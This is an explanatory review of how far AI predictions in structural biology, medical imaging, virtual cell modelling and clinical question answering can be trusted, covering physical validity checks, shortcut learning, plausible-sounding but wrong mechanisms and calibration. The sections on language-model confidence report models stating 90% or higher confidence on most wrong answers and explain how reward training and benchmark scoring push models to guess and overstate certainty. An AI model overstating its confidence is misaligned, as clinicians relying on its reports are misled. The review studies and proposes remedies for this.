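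The most common failure, found in 23.4% of predictions, was an atom of the ligand placed too close to an atom of the protein. The distance between them must be more than 0.75 times the sum of their van der Waals radii, which measure roughly how much space each atom takes up. Another 16% of predictions failed a check of *chirality*, or handedness. These showed a different molecule from the one the researchers had entered, which matters because many molecules have a mirror image that behaves differently in the body.

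AlphaFold 3's developers knew of both problems. In their own test, they divided a prediction's ranking score by 100 if it had either problem, which pushed it to the bottom of the list. But 4.4% of the chosen predictions still had the wrong handedness.

pLDDT can miss these faults as well. Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *CONFIDE*, studied complexes in which a small molecule holds two proteins together, and found predictions with high pLDDT and atoms less than 1.5 Å apart. The strength of the correlation between pLDDT and the actual error was only 0.42. It rose to 0.73 when they combined pLDDT with a measure taken from the network's internal states while it builds the structure.

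Filtering removes most impossible poses and rarely rejects every correct one. Broster and colleagues found that when all 25 poses were in the right place, at least one passed every check in 94.5% of cases. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1, instead steers the structure away from collisions and wrong handedness while generating it. This fixed most of the failures, but the share of ligands in the right place stayed the same. A pose that passes PoseBusters is therefore physically possible but may still be wrong.

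### Learned physics or remembered structures

A model that has learned how atoms attract and repel each other should work on new molecules, while one that recalls similar complexes from its training data should do well only where such complexes exist. To distinguish the two, Škrinjar and colleagues built Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 protein–ligand complexes published after the four models' training data ended. They measured each complex's similarity to its closest training example by multiplying how much of the binding pocket the two share by how much their ligands' poses overlap.

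All four models became less accurate as similarity to the training data fell. They often found the right pocket but placed the ligand in it incorrectly, so finding the pocket was not the main difficulty. Boltz-2 had nearly two more years of training data, which gave more of the test complexes a close relative in the training set but did not seem to help with the rest. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise poses. They also found that the usual safeguards against testing on familiar data are too weak. Developers often count a protein as new if less than 40% of its sequence matches any training example, but proteins below that limit can have the same fold, pocket and binding mode.

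*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, from 2024, argues that AlphaFold relies on memorized structures when it predicts proteins that can switch between two folds. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction*, from September 2026, reports that every co-folding method it tested did substantially worse on complexes that did not duplicate the training data. The docking program HADDOCK's first answer was high quality for 73.7% of those complexes, though its task was easier because the protein did not need to change shape. Kim and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which other researchers altered proteins to fill the binding site. The models still placed the ligand there with high confidence, although it could no longer fit.

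Kim and colleagues' own results are the best evidence to the contrary. They had unpublished experimental structures of hundreds of ligands bound to Mac1, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, and evaluated predictions for 489 of them. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands correctly and Boltz-2 placed 53%, while a docking program that started from a known structure of the protein placed 40%. Accuracy was not meaningfully related to a ligand's similarity to the Mac1 ligands published before training ended.

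The two findings can be reconciled. Kim and colleagues compared only ligands, and all of their ligands bind in one pocket, for which as many as 326 structures were public before the models' training data ended. The models could have learned from these structures which contacts are possible in the pocket, then applied that to new molecules. This goes beyond copying a pose and is very useful to a chemist working on a well-studied protein. But it falls short of modelling the physics of binding, because the models mostly failed when the protein itself had to move. AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted none of the 20 cases in which a loop of Mac1 swings open, and 4 of the 19 in which its backbone twists.

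Škrinjar and colleagues' similarity measure requires the true pose, so a chemist can't use it to check how familiar a new target is. Agreement between runs can be measured without the true pose, and it also predicted correct poses better than familiarity did when Broster and colleagues compared the two in cases where they conflicted. The top-ranked pose was correct in 82% of cases where the poses agreed closely but the complex was unlike anything in the training data, and in 31% of cases where the complex was familiar but the poses disagreed.

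## Whether a prediction rests on real biology

A model can be accurate and well calibrated in every test its developers run because it relies on a coincidental pattern in their data. At a hospital where that pattern is missing, its probabilities are wrong, and the doctor gets no warning. Many researchers therefore ask for *biological plausibility*, but they use the phrase for three different requirements.

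| Demand | Example of a failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses features that belong to the disease | A pneumonia model uses the hospital's stamp on the X-ray | Change the feature, or test the model where the feature no longer goes with the disease |
| The output respects known constraints | A predicted drug molecule overlaps the protein it binds | Check the output against the rule |
| The stated mechanism is right | A model explains a drug's effect by a pathway that is inactive in that cell | Compare each step with experiments |

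A model can meet one requirement but not another. For example, a ligand pose that passes PoseBusters is physically possible but may still be in the wrong place.

### X-ray models that recognise the hospital

*Shortcut learning* means relying on a feature that goes along with the outcome in the training data but is not part of the disease. The best-known medical example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept Indiana University's images for external validation. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

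| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the pooled images than on images from either hospital alone. In nearly three-quarters of the pooled pairs, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the one without was from NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUROC of 0.861.

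A second network, trained only to recognise the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Many parts of an image revealed the hospital, including the labels that mark the patient's left or right side.

The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana looks like a failure to work elsewhere, but 0.815 is as good as the network's result at either of its home hospitals. The pooled figure was simply too high. (The Indiana figure is also rough, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.)

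A second experiment gives better evidence that the shortcut was the cause. The team drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only where the pneumonia cases came from. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled images. When it was roughly ten times as common at one hospital, the AUROC rose on the pooled images but not in Indiana.

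The networks were also poorly calibrated when tested at a different hospital. The slope of the calibration plot, ideally 1, ranged from 0.047 for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH to 10.4 for one trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai. The large difference in prevalence between the two hospitals probably explains much of this.

Other shortcuts come from treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a drain on the X-ray means somebody has already made the diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that model performance fell on two public image collections when the researchers left out patients with drains. The patients without drains are the ones who may still need a diagnosis. Epic's first sepsis model seems to have had the same weakness, because the records it used included doctors' own orders.

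Newer models still take such shortcuts. When researchers asked a large multimodal model (one that handles both images and text) to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, one of the concepts it relied on most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads (*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, 2026). *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison across four public datasets in which the data mattered more than the network design, and no design was consistently robust to a change of dataset.

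*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (October 2026) searches a network for the components that respond to hospital markings. It focuses on models trained at a large teaching hospital and then used to screen for tuberculosis or pneumonia at a district clinic whose scanners stamp a different code or none.

Leaving out patients with drains is a crude test, because those patients differ from the others in more than the drain. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, tried to change one thing at a time. They used an image generator to add a single disease to a normal X-ray, then ran both versions through four existing models. Ideally only the score for the added disease would change, but in all four models the scores for the other diseases changed too. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia.

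Some of those changes may have been correct. For most of the diseases, the generator also produced an enlarged heart in 35–50% of images, although nobody had asked for one. Still, a model trained on both real and edited X-rays had a 1–11% higher AUROC for five of six diseases in external testing. But each edited image had only one added disease, and the new model tended to score a disease too low when another was present.

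### A predictor that ignores the drug

Cell biology has a close parallel to the pooled X-ray test. *Virtual cell* models predict how the activity of a cell's genes changes after a *perturbation*, such as a drug or an edit that switches a gene off. Laboratories can test only a small fraction of all combinations, so biologists want predictions for the rest. The simplest prediction is whether a given gene responds, meaning that its activity changes by more than chance would explain.

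Suppose gene A responds to nine of ten drugs and gene B to one of ten. A predictor ignores the drug and always gives gene A a 90% chance of responding and gene B a 10% chance. There are ten responses and ten non-responses, which makes 100 pairs to rank:

| Response | Non-response | Pairs | Credit for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | Gene B | 81 | 81 |
| Gene A | Gene A | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Gene B | Gene B | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
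| Gene B | Gene A | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC is 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Within each gene, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. The predictor is also perfectly calibrated, because genes given a 90% chance of responding do respond 90% of the time. But it would not help a biologist find a drug that affects gene B.

In *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this gene-frequency baseline to melanoma cells. They took each gene's response rate from experiments with 50 drugs and used it to predict the effects of 265 others. The AUROC was 0.990 overall and, inevitably, 0.500 within genes. Two recent neural networks built for the task, STATE and PerturbDiff, had overall AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.987. Their within-gene AUROCs were 0.492 and 0.511, so they were no better than the baseline at predicting which drugs affect a gene.

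Other measures can hide the same failure. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six virtual cell models with three simple baselines. In one test on immune cells from unfamiliar donors, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation above 0.9 for all nine. But of the 50 genes that a model predicted would respond most strongly, only about 35% were among the 50 that did.

For new drugs, two of the nine got the direction of change right for about 81% of the responding genes, but the changes they predicted were less than a third of the real size. A simple additive baseline got the overall size about right but the direction right only 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A lower average error also didn't guarantee finding the right genes. In a test on single-gene perturbations, the average error was about 10% lower for unfamiliar genes than for randomly chosen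 ones, but the overlap between predicted and real top genes was 23% lower. This can happen because average error covers all genes, including the many that hardly respond.

Simple baselines remain hard to beat. One ranked first for unfamiliar donors in VCBench and another for new drugs. *PRAXIS-VirtualCell* (Ma and Jiang, 2026) compared a simple additive model with GEARS, a widely used neural network, on 30 genetic perturbations. The additive model had the lower error on 25, including 15 of the 16 that combined several genes. However, Mao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which deep models beat baselines on measures designed to detect effects specific to each perturbation, so the question isn't settled.

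### Outputs that obey the rules

Software can check a prediction against known constraints without a new experiment. Ma and Jiang's system also runs metabolic models of the bacterium *E. coli* and a yeast. These models list a cell's chemical reactions and require the cell to make each substance as fast as it uses it up. If a normal cell can't grow on a nutrient under these rules, the system makes no prediction about what deleting a gene would do on that nutrient. This happened with *E. coli* on sucrose.

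The constraints ruled out impossible predictions, but many of those that remained were poor. Across 34,814 combinations of a nutrient and a deleted gene in *E. coli*, predicted and measured growth had a rank correlation of only 0.23. For 2,886 combinations in yeast, it was 0.01.

### Plausible mechanisms and wrong answers

Some developers hope language models will make virtual cells easier to trust, because the models can give reasons for their predictions. In *VCWorld*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) call their system a "white-box simulator". It gives a language model facts from biological databases and the results of similar experiments, and the model reasons step by step towards a prediction. Wei and colleagues report that the mechanisms the model proposes agree with published evidence.

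Yuan and colleagues tested prompts in this style with six language models on the melanoma data, where the correct answer was "yes, the gene responds" for 29.0% of questions. They multiplied each model's AUROC by the share of questions it answered. The table reports AUROC without that multiplication, to show ranking alone.

| Language model | Answered "yes" | AUROC within genes | The same, with contrasting evidence |
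|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92.1% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.2% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 54.2% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 29.3% | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26.8% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.3% | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Mistral 7B answered "yes" to nearly everything. A language model can connect almost any drug to almost any gene through a stress response, a shared pathway or a disease, and the connection reads like an explanation. The paper calls this overestimation systematic, but the last three of the six models in the table answered "yes" about as often as they should have, or less often. All six performed close to chance within genes. These results do not test VCWorld as published, because Wei and colleagues used a different language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

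Yuan and colleagues blame the way the prompts present evidence. VCWorld does retrieve examples with both outcomes, but they need not concern the gene in question. The proposed repair keeps the gene fixed. It finds tested drugs that are related to the new one in a network of biological databases, looks up what each did to the same gene, and separates those that changed it from those that did not. Each drug's vote counts more the closer it is to the new drug:

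score = votes for a response / all votes

For the drug bestatin and the gene *HSP90B1*, the votes were 6.277 for a response and 0.839 against, so the score was 0.88. Bestatin was missing from the network. In such cases the method uses evidence from drugs with similarly spelled names, and the prompt includes a warning to the language model that this evidence is weak.

With the new prompts, Mistral 7B's overall AUROC rose from 0.365 to 0.862 (as published, with the factor for unanswered questions). This rise may not reflect better understanding, because the new prompts also state how often the gene responds, and that number alone gives an AUROC of 0.990. The within-gene results are the better guide, and the table shows that they improved only slightly.

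The contrasting evidence worked better without a language model. A weighted vote, which also used genes with similar response patterns, had a within-gene AUROC of 0.574 on the melanoma data, or 0.627 with all the available experiments. For edits that switch genes off, the average over four cell lines was 0.703. The comparison between related perturbations therefore contains information about the specific perturbation, and the language models added little to it.

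None of this tests whether the stated mechanism is right. *PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PertReasonQA, a benchmark for that. A language model must predict whether a perturbation, such as a drug, raises a gene's activity, lowers it or leaves it unchanged, and list the steps that lead to that result. If a drug blocks protein A, A suppresses B, and B activates gene C, then the two negative steps cancel and C should go up. The benchmark counts an explanation as right if its steps form an unbroken chain from the perturbation to the gene and include at least half of the steps in a reference pathway.

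The researchers compared a general model, Qwen3-4B, with PertReasonLM, a version they had trained on such pathways. They tested both models with and without candidate pathways from a database in the prompt. Balanced accuracy is the accuracy averaged over the three possible outcomes, and guessing gives 0.333.

| Model | Pathways in prompt | Balanced accuracy | Right answer, wrong reason | Wrong answer, right reason |
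|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 0.343 | 27% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 0.364 | 3% | 53% |
| PertReasonLM | No | 0.695 | 42% | 11% |
| PertReasonLM | Yes | 0.704 | 1% | 28% |

When the prompt included the pathways, the models' explanations nearly always matched the reference, but their answers hardly improved. The models were probably copying the pathways without using them to reach an answer. So a biologist who finds that an explanation agrees with the literature has learned little about whether the prediction is correct.

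An explanation marked "wrong" may still be valid, because a drug may affect a gene through several routes in a cell, and the benchmark's developers selected reference pathways that fit the known outcome. A biology expert audited 160 of these reference pathways and found that 58.1% had support in the literature, 38.8% were uncertain and 3.1% were unsupported.

### Confidence in an untested gene edit

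If a virtual cell model is right about some perturbations and wrong about others, its users need to know which. Cheng, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *PRESCRIBE*, developed an evidential network that attaches a confidence score to each predicted gene edit:

confidence = 2 × evidence − spread

The evidence term is high when the training data include many edits that the network represents as similar to the new one. The spread term, which is on the same scale, measures how much the predicted cells vary, since the same edit can affect cells differently. When there is little evidence, the prediction falls back to an untreated cell. The predicted cell therefore looks much the same whether the edit probably does nothing or the network has no information about it, but the evidence term lets a biologist tell these cases apart.

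In an experiment on pairs of genes, the confidence score fell, as it should, when the number of genes missing from the training data rose from zero to one to two. Mao and colleagues tested other models on the same dataset and found that they predicted the wrong direction for 23%, 29% and 36% of the most strongly responding genes in those three cases.

Cheng and colleagues also discarded the least confident 5% or 10% of predictions and reported accuracy gains of over 3% compared with similar methods. That gain is hard to judge because when they discarded 5% at random as a control, the average correlation between predicted and real changes fell from 0.58 to 0.53. Random removal should make no difference on average, so the test seems noisy enough to produce changes of a few points by chance.

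They judged the confidence scores mainly by that same correlation across genes, which VCBench showed can be high even when a model has picked the wrong genes. The scores are also rankings, not probabilities, so they can help a laboratory choose which predictions to test first but not estimate how many will succeed.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London objects to requiring that a model be explainable before it is used. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Medical theories about mechanisms have often been wrong. London argues that patients may be worse off if hospitals choose a model they can explain over a more accurate one they can't. He thinks hospitals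 should rely on careful tests of a model's accuracy for its intended use.

One reply is that drugs and predictive models usually face different tests. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the treated patients are not systematically sicker or healthier than the others. A test on held-out X-rays from the training hospitals leaves any link between hospital and disease in place, so a model can easily pass by recognising the hospital. London does ask for validation in the intended use, which could expose this shortcut if the link is absent there. His argument is convincing against requiring a known mechanism, but it gives no reason to accept a model that relies on a hospital stamp.

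Another reply is that nobody can validate a model in every setting, and knowing the mechanism helps predict where it will fail. Kim and colleagues offer some support. Training on pathways as well as outcomes raised balanced accuracy from 0.613 to 0.681, more than extra training on outcomes alone did. The benefit did not extend to combinations of genes, where accuracy fell from 0.554 to 0.535.

Demanding plausibility can also penalise real discoveries. In the early 1980s, most doctors thought that bacteria could not survive in stomach acid, so the proposal that a bacterium causes ulcers seemed implausible, though it was correct. PertReasonQA has this kind of bias because it can assess reasoning only where a known pathway fits the outcome. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour well-studied genes.

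It is sensible to ask for more evidence when a prediction is surprising, rather than reject it outright. ClinGen's method already requires stronger evidence for a variant with a low prior probability. Some of the most useful tests also require no opinion about what is plausible. Researchers can edit one feature of an image, try the model at a hospital where the disease is rarer, or compare drugs within a single gene. Such tests should distinguish a real discovery from a prediction that relies on a hospital stamp.

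## Whether language models know when they are wrong

Language models answer medical questions fluently, and their right and wrong answers read much the same. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, on 1,373 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and asked it for a probability for each answer option. It answered 83% correctly. It gave a probability of 90% or more to 180 of its 237 wrong answers, so a doctor who trusted answers at or above that level would have accepted three-quarters of the errors.

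### Four ways to get a confidence

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities are one of four sources researchers use to estimate the model's confidence.

| Method | How it works | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer | How likely the model is to produce that wording |
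| Stated confidence | Ask the model to add a number, such as "80% sure" | What the model writes when someone asks how certain it is |
| Agreement | Ask the same question many times and count how many answers match | How stable the answer is |
| Trained estimator | Train a second model, or an extra layer, on answers already marked right or wrong | How much an answer resembles earlier right or wrong ones |

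Companies do not always release token probabilities. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho requested them for GPT-6 Sol but got an incomplete set, so they used the confidence the model stated instead. Stated confidence is available for any model and is usually the only measure a user sees, but it changes with the wording of the request. Measuring agreement between answers requires many runs and, like agreement between AlphaFold's poses, cannot reveal an error that every run repeats. A trained estimator needs labelled answers from the same kind of task. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

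To measure calibration, researchers need a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether it is right. Multiple-choice questions provide both, but free text provides neither. Suppose a model, given a case of chest pain, would write "heart attack" with a probability of 40%, "myocardial infarction" with 35% and "angina" with 25%. The first two are the same diagnosis, so that diagnosis has a total probability of 75%, but its most likely wording has only 40%. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied together. An answer of 20 tokens at 95% each has a probability of 36%. The usual correction is to take the 20th root, which gives 95% again, but neither number is the chance that the answer is right.

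Judging whether a long answer is correct is also hard. A discharge letter can contain thirty true statements and one wrong dose, so evaluators must decide whether to grade the whole letter or each statement. Some researchers group answers by meaning before counting them, but the field has no agreed standard.

Developers could at least report calibration for the multiple-choice tests they already run. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

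### Medical tests of recent models

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that writes no text. Jev returns a probability for each option the user supplies, and TypeSafe trained it to make these probabilities match observed frequencies. The table covers the exam questions and 915 difficult diagnoses from published case reports. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer was given a higher probability than a wrong one.

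| | Exam, GPT-6 Sol | Exam, Jev | Difficult cases, GPT-6 Sol | Difficult cases, Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.7% | 74.8% | 82.4% | 59.8% |
| ECE | 0.146 | 0.063 | 0.084 | 0.105 |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Answers with a probability of 90% or more | 93.2% | 52.9% | 71.1% | 17.3% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 85.9% | 93.4% | 91.1% | 75.9% |

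On the exam, Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol and better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be right, but this gave it no practical advantage. If a clinic accepted only the most confident half of the answers, about 94% would be right with either model, because GPT-6 Sol made fewer mistakes overall. On the difficult cases, Jev's confidence was of little use. A clinic that had set a 90% threshold using exam questions would have expected 93% accuracy but got 76% on these cases.

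GPT-6 Sol's probabilities gave some indication of which answers were wrong. Only 7% of its exam answers had a probability below 90%, and about 60% of those were wrong, so a doctor who checked only that 7% would have seen a quarter of the errors. But the probabilities were far off. Answers with a probability of 80–90% were right only 41% of the time. Both models could also be less accurate in a clinic than on this test, because the questions and answers were public before either model came out and may have been in the training data.

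Smaller models did poorly on photographs as well. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares three models' diagnoses with dermatologists' diagnoses. Gemini 3 Flash Preview agreed with the dermatologists in 67% of the cases where it rated its confidence 5 out of 5, and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did so in 47%. The models' confidence ratings barely fell when the dermatologists were unsure (correlations of 0.05 to 0.18), which are the cases a clinic would most want to refer.

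### Older models and recalibration

*A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness*, from 2025, tested nine language models on 13 datasets of biomedical text, with tasks such as picking out the treatment and the outcome in a trial report. It used a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that gives partial credit for partly correct answers. Medicine-Llama3-8B had the lowest average error (29.8%) and Flan-T5-XXL ranked first on five datasets, though both models are small and long out of date. The error averaged 27.3% when confidence came from agreement among repeated answers and 42.0% when the models stated their confidence themselves.

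The study recalibrated the scores using isotonic regression and histogram binning, which sorts the scores into ranges and replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its range. At best, recalibration reduced the average error to between 0.1% and 4.1%.

Even a useless model can have an ECE near zero, so those low figures do not show that the confidence had become useful. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) illustrates this with two models that anyone can download. Both were strongly overconfident on exam questions, and temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error. But discarding the least confident answers helped substantially only where the model was most accurate.

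### Laboratory images and experiments

Language models poorly predicted how drugs affect cells, and tests on other laboratory tasks suggest that their stated confidence would give little warning of such failures. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 161 questions about images that biologists routinely interpret, such as gels, plasmid maps and flow cytometry plots. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 26.5% correctly.

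Lau and colleagues also had nine models rate their confidence from 1 to 5. For seven of them, answers rated 4 or 5 were 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest, but still at best 30% correct. The other two rated more than 96% of their answers 4 or 5, which left too few others to compare. Accuracy rises a great deal when models can use software to crop, enlarge and measure the images, as with Claude Opus 5, which went from 24% to 66%. The models rated their confidence without these tools, so the ratings may be a poor guide to how a system that has them performs in a laboratory.

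*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models could predict the results of 405 recent experiments, half of them in biology. The models got 14–26% right and human experts about 20%. The experts also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. Since they were right only about 20% of the time overall, at most a quarter of their predictions can have been in that top group.

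The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence or feasibility they reported, but it rose with the experts' feasibility ratings. A laboratory might therefore do better to ask a scientist which of a model's predictions to trust. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now about a year old.

Some newer models have done much better in a physics test. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) had AI agents measure how a material conducts and stores heat, and asked them for ranges that were 95% certain to contain the true values. The agents were not told that the simulator they used to fit their data sometimes left out real physics. When it did, Claude Fable 5.2's ranges contained the true values 99% of the time and GPT-6 Astra's 94%, but Claude Opus 5.5's only 62%.

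The two best models, Astra and Fable, chose experiments, such as gentle heating, in which the faulty simulator was still accurate. They did not succeed by giving vague answers. Astra's typical error was 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus, though its ranges were about as wide as Opus's or narrower. Asking models for wider ranges did not help. The "real" material was also a simulation, so the researchers knew the exact answers, which biologists seldom do.

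### Why training can inflate confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, using log-loss, a strictly proper scoring rule. Models at this stage are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Developers then train the model to give answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, this training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy.

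A simple reward for right answers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a set of symptoms fits two diagnoses, and that A is right in 60% of such cases and B in 40%. The model answers A with probability *q*, and gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

This is highest when *q* is 1, so training pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A is right only 60% of the time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also predicts that such a reward will cause overconfidence. Confidence that the model states in words does not affect the reward, so this training does nothing to keep it accurate.

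Benchmarks give developers the same incentive. Most of them give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, so a model that guesses when it is unsure will score higher than one that answers "I don't know."

### A reward for honest confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a remedy called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model states a confidence *c* with each answer, and the reward includes a penalty based on the Brier score:

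reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

Here *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

*p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

For diagnosis A, with *p* at 60%, the options are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
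| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Stating 60% earns the most. The model also still gains by choosing the likelier diagnosis, because B could earn at most 0.16 (0.4²).

The penalty must have an upper limit, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. If the penalty were log-loss, a model that answered A and honestly stated 60% confidence would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. It would do better to give a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero.

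Models trained this way still give rather coarse confidence values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that on programming tasks the stated values cluster on a few numbers, and that right and wrong answers share those numbers. One likely reason, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that training can learn only from values the model already produces. If a model nearly always writes "95%", it will rarely produce "60%", so training has few chances to reinforce the lower value when it would receive a higher reward.

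### Two methods for clinical predictions

CURA (Clinical Uncertainty Risk Alignment; Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a method for training small language models that read hospital discharge notes and output a risk, such as the risk of death within seven days. It adds two terms to the usual training loss. One penalises the model for high certainty about patients it gets wrong. The other pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the event rate among the 100 or 200 most similar patients, most strongly where those patients' outcomes were mixed.

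The table gives Brier scores for the language model BioGPT. The last column, calculated from how common each outcome was, is the score for giving every patient the average risk.

| Outcome | Patients affected | Usual training | CURA | Average risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
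| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| More than a day in intensive care | 2.50% | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

Miller, in *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know*, quotes Wang as saying that CURA's main result is better calibration with no loss in telling high-risk from low-risk patients. This holds when CURA is compared with usual training, and the AUROC for seven-day mortality rose from 0.85 to 0.89. But on all five outcomes, CURA's Brier score was worse than the score from predicting the same probability for every patient.

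The likely cause of the error is class weighting, which CURA keeps and which pushes up the predicted risks of rare outcomes. The model ranks patients well for deaths after discharge, so ordinary recalibration, such as Platt or temperature scaling, would probably correct most of the error there. Wang and colleagues compared CURA with ensembles and dropout sampling, but not with either of these scaling methods.

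In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) instead changed the form of the output. Their model takes a medical image and returns a probability for each candidate answer, as Jev does for text. For comparison, they trained a version that writes its answers, and reconstructed that version's probabilities from its tokens.

In three of four kinds of task, the new model's reliability error was 9 to 126 times lower than that of the version that writes. This measure squares the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies, so a 126-fold reduction means the gaps shrank about 11-fold. Accuracy changed much less. Balanced accuracy in classification was 69%, compared with 65% for the writing version, which was still better at counting blood cells. The ratios are rough because each kind of task had only 126 to 200 test cases. The new model also got more training information from each image, so the output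 format may not explain all of the improvement.

### What abstaining costs

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. For 162 of the exam questions that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho used, the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", and 100 of these were about an organ that doesn't exist. GPT-6 Sol chose that option for 8.6% of the 162. It had no warning in the prompt that some questions might be unanswerable. In an earlier study, such warnings raised the rate for GPT-4o, an older model, from 3.7% to about 50%.

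Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and when to give a vaccine. The form for the answers included a way to decline. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.0% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 92.6% |
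| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.1% | 12.4% | 1.5% | 87.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.9% | 16.1% | 0% | 83.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.7% | 24.8% | 20.4% | 68.8% |
| Mistral Small | 53.3% | 46.7% | 0% | 53.3% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 and Mistral Small gave about the same number of right answers, but Haiku gave only about half as many wrong ones. Haiku also declined to answer one question in five, and a doctor using it would have to look those answers up. Epstein ran the Claude 5.5 models through different software from the others, which may account for some of the refusals. GPT-6 Astra hardly ever declined and still made far fewer errors than Haiku.

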